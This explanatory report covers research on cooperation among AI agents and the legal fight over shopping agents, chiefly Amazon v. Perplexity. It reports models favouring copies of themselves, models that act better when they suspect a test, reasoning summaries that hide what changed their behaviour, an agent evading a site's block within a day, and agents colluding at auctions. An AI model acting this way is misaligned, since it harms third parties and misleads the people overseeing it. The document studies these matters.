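The incentive in the experiment was large enough to make defecting unprofitable if the other players retaliated. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point immediately. If the others then defect in every later round, the player loses 1 point per round, an expected total of 4 points if each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Even if the others defect for only three rounds, the expected loss is about 2 points.

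The models punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, since partners lacked a history only at the start. Still, players had little reason to build a good record if it earned them no better treatment than having no record.

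In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler records, the models also cooperated less when another round was more likely. About 54 per cent of moves were cooperative when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, compared with 41 per cent at 80 per cent and 32 per cent at 90 per cent. A longer future should make a good record more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive and do not explain it, but they suggest that models may handle long histories badly, which could also be why the fuller records did worse than the simpler ones.

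### When better-scoring models spread

Selection might correct some of these mistakes, because users could abandon models that score badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting those that earned more points gain share over 1,000 steps.

Without any added arrangement, selection reduced average cooperation from 7 to 2 per cent, and GPT-4o lost out because it sometimes cooperated. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, average cooperation rose to at least 99 per cent. Models that kept defecting, or failed to delegate to a good mediator, earned less and lost share.

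Some models did well at first only because others were generous. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen initially averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone contributes, while Claude averaged 0.85. Qwen had the second-highest score in the initial mix of models but the second-lowest after the mix changed.

This is the experimental result most favourable to counterparty enforcement, because it suggests that competition for users can spread cooperation once defection is no longer advantageous. But it doesn't cover reputation, the arrangement most like a shared record of restaurant guests. Partners under reputation have to vary, so the researchers could not calculate how each model would score against a changing population.

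### Why other studies found stronger effects of reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, found far more cooperation than CoopEval did. They gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a reputation system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents. The researchers tested RepuNet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game, with five runs of each.

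| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are cooperation rates over the last five rounds. Gossip raised them by only a few points, perhaps because it contained few warnings. In the energy-saving game, about 90 per cent of the gossip was praise.

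Several differences could explain the gap between 93 per cent with RepuNet and 41 per cent in CoopEval. Ren and colleagues told some agents to care about the group, whereas CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the same mix of agents cooperated only 9 per cent of the time without RepuNet. Ren and colleagues' agents could also avoid bad partners, while players in CoopEval had to play whomever they met and could punish only by defecting. RepuNet is closer to the situation of websites in this respect, because websites usually punish by refusing to deal. But the agents without RepuNet also formed connections, so choosing partners was not enough without reputations to guide the choice.

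How a record is written also seems to affect cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes experiments in which self-interested models decide whether to give something up to help one another. According to a summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip in ordinary language can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before acting. Replacing the messages with a two-valued signal reduced cooperation from 69 to 36 per cent for Qwen3-235B and from 94 to 81 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, though some other models stayed above 90 per cent. Most models also cooperated much less without a shared convention for what the signals meant. Reviewers on the ERC-8004 registries have a similar problem because they use the same tag for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100.

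de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave models a simple label instead of a history. Before 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each model that its partner was cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. The partner then followed a script that was either generous or exploitative, and showed a facial expression after each round. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 times.

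On average across these models and a group of people from an earlier study, players cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 33.4 per cent with those labelled competitive. The partner's actual behaviour had a larger effect than the label on every model, but only slightly larger on GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label had an effect of 0.66 on GPT-4o and 0.016 on people. A false bad report could therefore harm an honest agent more among agents like GPT-4o than among people.

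This is compatible with the weak results for reputation in CoopEval, because the two experiments test different parts of the mechanism. de Melo and colleagues measured how models treat a partner with a given reputation. In CoopEval, models also had to protect their own reputations and interpret raw histories. If labels are easier for models to use than raw histories, a platform might do better to tell agents that a guest is reliable than to send them a log of the guest's bookings.

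In a second study, de Melo and colleagues tested newer models that reason before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). The models relied mainly on the partner's conduct and reputation, and facial expressions mattered only in some conditions. Behaviour at the end of the game ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. A restaurant may face a similar risk of defection from an agent whose user is leaving town and is unlikely to return.

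In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied how widely information about an agent's conduct should be shared. The agents, which were programs that learn by trial and error rather than language models, shared opinions with nobody, with their neighbours or with everyone. How widely they shared affected how much they cooperated. But the training rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation, so the experiment can't show whether agents would come to value a reputation only because of how others treat them.

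### Incentives, dispositions and similarity

An agent that gives up a spare table to another diner's agent could have several reasons. It might expect a platform to record the act and reward it later, or its training might have made it considerate towards everyone. It might also treat the other agent as a copy of itself, and cooperate because it values the copy's success or can predict what the copy will do.

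Which explanation is right matters to counterparties. Cooperation that depends on incentives will stop when nobody keeps a record. Cooperation that comes from a considerate disposition doesn't need records, but a developer can change that disposition in the next version. An agent that cooperates because the other party is similar to it may not cooperate with a restaurant or with agents built on other models.

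Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, explain how experiments can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time:

1. Tell the agent that future partners will see its choices, and change nothing else. If it becomes more cooperative, incentives are part of the reason.
2. Let it give its partner something that is hard to use for any further purpose, such as a task the partner prefers. If it gives up its own preferred task when it can expect nothing in return, this suggests that it values the partner's interests.
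3. Describe the partner differently without changing how useful cooperation would be. If behaviour changes, a disposition towards certain partners is at work. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive.
4. Describe the partner in a way that should change how useful cooperation would be. If behaviour stays the same, incentives probably don't explain it. If behaviour changes, the cause is still unclear.

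Each test assumes that the change affects only what the researcher intended, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several.

One experiment tested GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated environment. Each model earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. If its balance fell below zero, the environment would shut it down. The model chose between packages that assigned tasks and credits to itself and another model.

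GPT Sol showed a mixture of motives. It valued its partner's credits as much as its own if the prompt called the partner its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It would often accept its own shutdown to give the partner 10,000 extra credits if the partner was a continuation, but almost never if the partner was a fork. The two descriptions were otherwise identical, so cooperating had the same practical value in both cases, which suggests that the difference came from a disposition. GPT Sol also gave others more credits and preferred tasks when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it responded to incentives too. GLM behaved similarly.

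Claude Fable, by contrast, valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own even when its choices were private. Making those choices public changed little, so a reputation system would have added almost nothing in this environment.

Perrault and Wilder tested whether models cooperate because they can predict their copies. They told the models that many simulated runs would follow and that success meant a high average number of credits. Copies could have done well under this rule by helping one another, but GPT Sol and GLM became more selfish. Fable began to favour its own continuation and forks over other models. If agents in a market behaved like Fable, those built on the same model might help one another at everyone else's expense.

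Fable's generosity seems to conflict with CoopEval, where an earlier Claude model defected like the other models when nothing discouraged it. This may be because CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, while Perrault and Wilder told them that there was no correct answer and the choice was theirs. The Claude versions also differ, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. But Perrault and Wilder stress that framing can dramatically change what current models do. An agent told to get the best table no matter what might therefore be less considerate, and penalties would then matter more.

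Researchers can't settle the question just by reading a model's reasoning. In CoopEval, an AI judge found that models most often justified their decisions by self-interest and strategic calculation. But Perrault and Wilder found that GPT Sol's behaviour sometimes changed with little or no sign of the cause in its reasoning summaries. Models may also suspect that they are being tested. GLM mentioned this possibility in 19 per cent of sampled responses when its choices were private and 27 per cent when they were public, so some of its better behaviour in public could have been a response to a suspected test.

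### From games to real errands

A model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can read the exact payoff of each move. An agent booking a restaurant has to realise that reserving a spare table keeps someone else from eating there, and estimate both the chance of a ban and how much its user would mind one. An agent that responds well to stated payoffs might still reserve spare tables because it doesn't recognise the dilemma.

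CoopEval's records of conduct were also always accurate, no agent could return under a new name, and the software carried out every contract. Real records contain mistakes and false reports, and some agents have no stable identity to attach a record to. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that well-known rules for using reputations can become unstable when information is private and noisy. Reputation did poorly in CoopEval even without these problems. Contracts would lose some of their advantage if nobody could prove who had defected.

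The models had no users either, so no one lost an account or was unable to book dinner because of what a model did. The simulation of selection assumes, but doesn't test, that users move towards models that score better. Real users see only their own errands and, like the investor who used Instinct, may not know that their agent is causing trouble.

The claims about users described earlier don't fill this gap. Cloudflare's Becker was predicting that people would turn to agents that ignore the rules, and the suggestion that consumers prefer agents without limits was a suspicion. A useful study would record what people do after their agents are refused. Some might switch to a better-behaved agent or turn off a setting that holds backup tables. Others might take their business to another site or run the agent on their own computer. Refusals encourage cooperation only if enough users switch to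 better-behaved agents or change their settings, and none of these experiments measured how many would.

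## What counterparties have reason, and legal power, to punish

The experiments assumed that somebody would punish defection. Real businesses decide whether to punish an agent, and most think first of their own profits. A business may tolerate an agent that harms other people, or refuse a harmless one because it never looks at advertisements. A business may also get less help from the law than it expects, as Amazon found when it sued Perplexity.

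### When refusing an agent is profitable

Suppose a customer sends her agent to a shop that makes a profit of S on the sale. Let H be what the agent's conduct costs the shop, for example in extra load on its servers. Serving the agent earns the shop S − H. If the shop refuses, there is a probability r that she comes back and buys in person, and she then also sees advertisements and suggestions worth A to the shop. Refusing the agent is the more profitable choice when

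r·(S + A) > S − H

The table uses invented figures, with a profit of $3 on each sale.

| Business | Customers who return in person | Extra profit when they do | Expected profit from refusing | Refusing pays if the agent costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large marketplace with advertising | 80% | $2 | $4.00 | Nothing |
| The same marketplace without advertising | 80% | $0 | $2.40 | $0.60 |
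| Small shop | 20% | $0 | $0.60 | $2.40 |

The first marketplace gains by refusing even an agent that costs it nothing. The small shop puts up with an agent that costs it $2 a visit, because most of the customers it turned away would not come back. The formula does not include harm to anyone else.

Amazon has advertising income to protect, and recently reported almost $20 billion of it in a single quarter, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to keep out AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants, including Buy for Me and Rufus. Rufus recommends products and manages carts, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A shopper who relies on Perplexity's agent has less use for them.

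That doesn't prove that Amazon blocks agents to protect its advertising. Amazon gives other reasons, including the security of customers' accounts, and the same block serves both purposes. Some of its reasons are hard to classify. For example, Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products that don't reflect their history (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*), but personalisation both helps some customers find what they want and helps Amazon sell.

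The reason for a refusal matters because good conduct won't overturn a refusal that has nothing to do with conduct. A fee could solve this. In the example, the marketplace would be as well off admitting the agent if it charged $1 an order, and some customers would pay that to avoid shopping in person. Competition could also solve it, because the marketplace would make more by admitting agents if rival shops welcomed them and fewer than 60 per cent of refused customers came back.

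### When the people who lose are outside the deal

Some misconduct is profitable for everyone in a position to punish it. Suppose two collectors each send an agent to an auction site that often sells old cameras. Each collector would pay up to $300 for a camera, and all the other bidders stop at $200. If both agents bid, the price rises to $300, but if they take turns, the winner pays $200. Both collectors gain, and the seller of each camera receives $100 less.

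Each agent has a reason to punish the other for not colluding, and none to punish it for colluding. Each collector saves $100 on every second camera, and with d at 0.9 those future savings are worth more than $400 today. Bidding out of turn would gain a collector at most $100 and end the arrangement. The threat of losing future dealings, which can make an agent keep to one restaurant table, here sustains a small cartel. A reputation system that recorded which agents keep their promises could even help the two agents find each other.

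The auction site has some reason to step in. If it takes a tenth of the sale price as commission, it loses $10 a camera and the seller loses the other $90. The site can also see that the two agents never bid against each other, while each seller sees only one disappointing auction. But the site may decide that $10 a camera doesn't justify an investigation that could drive away two regular buyers.

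eBay's rule against buying agents that lack its permission would keep both agents out. It would also keep out an agent that bid honestly for one camera, since the rule depends on permission and not on conduct. If eBay approved some agents, it could make independent bidding a condition of approval, and it would then have something to take away from an agent that colluded.

Businesses sometimes act for people who aren't part of a sale. A ticket seller gets the full price whether a fan or a reseller buys the ticket, but in 2007 Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats, and won on several legal theories. The fans who missed out were also Ticketmaster's customers, so it had a reason to care about them. The law professor Eric Goldman recalls the case in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

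People with no connection to a business can't count on it to punish agents that harm them. The reasons Amazon gave for blocking Meta's Muse concerned its own store and its customers' data, not the Signal users whose private messages Muse had been reading. Competition and privacy laws exist largely because the parties to a deal can't be relied on to protect everyone else.

### Who pays for the deterrent

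Even a business that has been harmed may not want to pay for punishment. Suppose a restaurant learns that a guest who has booked for tonight usually books three restaurants for the same evening. She will probably turn up this time, and her dinner would bring in $30 of profit. Refusing her would discourage her and others from hoarding tables, and that deterrence is worth $1 to each of the city's 60 restaurants. The refusal is worth $60 to the group, but the restaurant that makes it loses $30 and gains only $1. Any of the 60 restaurants would therefore probably seat her.

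Economists call this a second-order problem, because punishing defectors in a social dilemma is a social dilemma too. It arises with guests who defected against somebody else, or who defect only now and then, but not with a guest the restaurant expects to lose money on, since it gains by refusing her.

A booking platform can solve the problem if it is large enough. A platform that handles 40 of the 60 restaurants and acts to protect their combined profits gains $40 from the refusal, at a cost of $30.

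A shared list works as a deterrent only if members have to honour it, because a restaurant with empty tables still makes money by seating a customer on it. In Milgrom and colleagues' model of medieval trade, merchants who didn't check a trading partner's record lost the judge's protection.

Card companies can refuse a payment themselves, so no shop has to choose to lose the sale. They also deal with disputes from every shop, so they benefit from deterring misuse anywhere. This doesn't help with free restaurant bookings, where there is no payment to refuse.

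A content-delivery company such as Cloudflare can notice the same agent on many sites at once, and its default blocks mean the owner of a small site doesn't have to detect agents or decide whether to block them.

These companies lose very little when they turn a customer away, so they can afford to enforce but have less reason to worry about mistakes. Suppose a shop makes $3 on a purchase and the card company makes 5 cents, and whoever approves a bad purchase has to spend $10 sorting out the dispute. The shop would accept the order if the chance of a dispute were below about 30 per cent, while the card company would refuse it if the chance were above 0.5 per cent. Many of the customers the card company refused would be honest, and the shop would lose most of the profit.

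Companies in this position can also cut an agent off from much of the web with one decision. An operator that annoys a single restaurant can take its users elsewhere, but if Cloudflare puts its agent in the wrong category, the operator loses access to many sites at once and can appeal only to Cloudflare. Cloudflare also profits when sites feel the need to control agents.

There is still a good case for such intermediaries. A small shop could not tell a shopping agent from a reseller's bot without help, and the alternative to a competent filter is often a crude one that blocks everybody on a shared network. Cloudflare's customers can also change its defaults, though how much protection that gives depends on how many of them look at the settings. Having several competing filters would spread the power, but it would also let a badly behaved operator look for the most lenient one.

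### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Large companies can also ask a court to punish an operator. Amazon's case against Perplexity was the first to test how far a federal appeals court would let them use anti-hacking laws to do so.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to include identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Perplexity had an obvious reason to decline, since identifying the agent would have meant losing access to the store.

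PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, then sued in November. The complaint also alleges that in November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon said that repeatedly tracking and blocking Perplexity had cost it a significant amount, according to Retail Insight Network.

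Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

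In its complaint, Amazon called this trespass and argued that using code instead of a lockpick made it no less unlawful. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Perplexity also said that passwords stayed on customers' own computers and that easier shopping would mean more sales.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, a rival social network had accessed Facebook with users' permission, and the appeals court held that it also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told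 it to stay out.

Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

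### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges set the injunction aside. They reached their decision by looking closely at how the Assistant shops. The law firm Wilson Sonsini and Cooley describe the process in similar terms:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on her own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
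3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
5. The Assistant carries them out in her browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers therefore exchange messages only with the user's computer, not with Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued that this made no difference because Perplexity's servers were directing every step. Perplexity compared the Assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in a shopper's address and card details.

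The judges sided with Perplexity. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that the user entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help. McCarthy quotes the opinion as saying, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The Assistant could not be the intruder, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person.

The panel pointed out that the court in *Power Ventures*, which had seemed to settle the matter in Amazon's favour, had assumed that the rival network accessed Facebook and had analysed only whether that access was authorised. The rival's own systems had also directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

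Because the CFAA is a criminal law, the judges resolved doubts about its meaning in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the state law also concerns the person who gains or causes access.

The panel then compared the harm to each side. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this weak and abstract as evidence of lasting harm. They also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

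The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they limited the decision to access under these two laws on the facts before them. A company with more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted a website directly, might still count as gaining access. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel did not decide the questions of authorisation or loss, and that it ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on an early record.

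### What remains of the case

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin, Amazon relied more on contract law than on hacking law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. That accusation could matter a great deal, because the August decision depended on what those servers do.

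On 20 November, Judge Chesney heard Perplexity's request to dismiss the new complaint and indicated that at least one claim, about work by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The appeals court's reasoning would apply poorly to that claim, since an employee testing the agent on Amazon is not a customer running an errand. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues, and Amazon could still win on those claims or others.

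The August decision has given operators a reason to care where their agents run. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. Miller (2026, *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*) expects a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. The ruling would protect Instinct, which runs on a cloud computer, less than it protects Comet.

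This conflicts with the effort to make agents identifiable. If other agents work like OpenAI's Dots, which signs only its cloud requests, the design that carries less legal risk for the operator will also be the hardest for websites to recognise.

### Blocks and contracts

Amazon lost a claim under a hacking law, but that did not oblige it to serve anyone's agent. It blocked Muse in September without asking a court for permission, and any website can do the same.

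A right to block is worth less if operators can legally get round the block. Perplexity allegedly got round one within a day, and the courts have not settled whether that is legal. Wilson Sonsini lists several legal theories that the Ninth Circuit left open, including a federal ban on getting round technical protections, interference with a contract, and trespass to chattels (an old claim for meddling with somebody's property, which websites now use to protect their servers). Ropes & Gray suggests the hacking law is likely to give most protection where a site puts its data behind a clear barrier such as a login. A login doesn't help much against a personal agent, because its user has a valid one.

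Contracts may work better. In a footnote, the panel said that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a ruling from the Ninth Circuit that collecting public information from LinkedIn was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

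A contract binds only the people who agree to it. On a shopping site those are mostly the customers, so the site's simplest remedy is to act against them. Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who direct agents against its rules. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has closed an account over Perplexity's Assistant, although it has spent heavily on suing Perplexity.

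The cost of enforcement probably explains at least some of this. A shop that makes $3 a week from a customer gives up about $150 a year when it closes her account, and if she is annoyed enough she will tell her friends. Suing the operator avoids penalising customers. It could also discourage other operators, whose agents trouble many other shops, so Amazon was paying for a benefit that its competitors would share. The decision affects those competitors too. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) calls it an early and influential guidepost for retailers facing outside agents, and for now it weighs against relying on the hacking laws.

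If the customer is the one who accesses the site, the decision may also make her liable for that access. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and whether the same reasoning would have let Ticketmaster sue only the brokers and not the company that supplied their software. He sees a risk in letting sites add more contractual barriers, because people could face serious legal trouble just for failing to check whether they may visit a site.

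### A right to refuse and a right to delegate

Amazon's spokesperson defended a site's right to refuse shopping agents by comparing them to online travel agencies that sell airline tickets and to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon holds its customers' addresses, payment details and purchase histories, and customers are likely to blame it if an agent mishandles that data.

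A broader argument for a right to refuse, which doesn't depend on Amazon's motives, is that counterparties need it to penalise defecting agents. If the law made restaurants accept any agent a diner sent, they could not turn away one that had held three tables every Friday for a month. They could only require deposits or complain to the agent's operator.

Perplexity holds that shoppers are entitled to use whatever AI they want. A customer may browse Amazon with any browser and log in with a password manager. If she may also ask a friend to order something from her account, it is hard to see why she shouldn't ask a program. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon's reading would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

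The case also matters to people who don't use shopping agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union told the court that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Researchers often use automated tools to study large platforms, sometimes against the platforms' wishes.

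Wu proposes that the right to delegate depend on whom the agent was acting for, which he considers a firmer basis than the location of a server. Courts would presume that an operator whose agent follows the user's directions shares her right of access. The operator would lose that protection if it used her session for its own ends, such as gathering data for another product. On the facts found so far, Wu thinks Perplexity passes this test, even though it disguised the Assistant after Amazon tried to block it.

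This would remove the incentive to move agents onto users' computers just for legal reasons. But it tests only whether an agent is loyal to its user, and an agent that books three tables to give her a choice would pass. Wu would leave websites free to respond outside hacking law by closing accounts, blocking agents by technical means and suing for breach of contract, so a restaurant could still act against an agent that hoards tables.

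Amazon receives other companies' agents and also sends out its own, Buy for Me. Wu argues that a rule letting any platform create federal liability just by objecting can't last when every major platform does both. Amazon replies, in effect, that its own agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. If everyone followed that rule, Muse would have to identify itself and Amazon could still turn it away, just as any brand could turn away Buy for Me. The rule would be consistent, but it would suit Amazon better than most companies, because many customers will go to Amazon with or without an agent, while a small brand that opts out may lose sales it needs.

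A narrower right to delegate might fit counterparty enforcement better. A very large platform could be required to admit agents that identify themselves and keep to the limits it sets for human customers. It could still exclude any agent or user that broke those limits. Access would then depend on conduct, and the platform could no longer cite advertising as a reason to refuse agents. Somebody would have to check its reasons, however, because it could easily describe a commercial refusal as a security measure.

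Some companies are settling the matter by agreement. Wu points to Shopify's Agentic Storefronts, which let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems, and to a standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets shops sell through agents while remaining the legal seller. Such agreements can include rules of conduct and a way to cut off an operator that breaks them. A new operator with a few hundred users may find them harder to get, however well its agent behaves.

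A company that blocks outside agents to protect its own assistant risks a complaint under competition law. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). American competition law seldom forces a company to deal with a rival, so this kind of argument is hard to win.

Regulators are already examining Amazon's advertising business, which agents threaten. The Federal Trade Commission and 22 state attorneys general accuse Amazon of misleading advertisers about how it priced sponsored listings, according to Digiday, and Amazon disputes this. The case doesn't concern agents' access to the site. A regulator that did take up access would want to know how many customers come back to shop for themselves after Amazon refuses their agents. If nearly all of them do, Amazon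 loses little by refusing even the best-behaved agent, and rival shops are putting little pressure on it to change.
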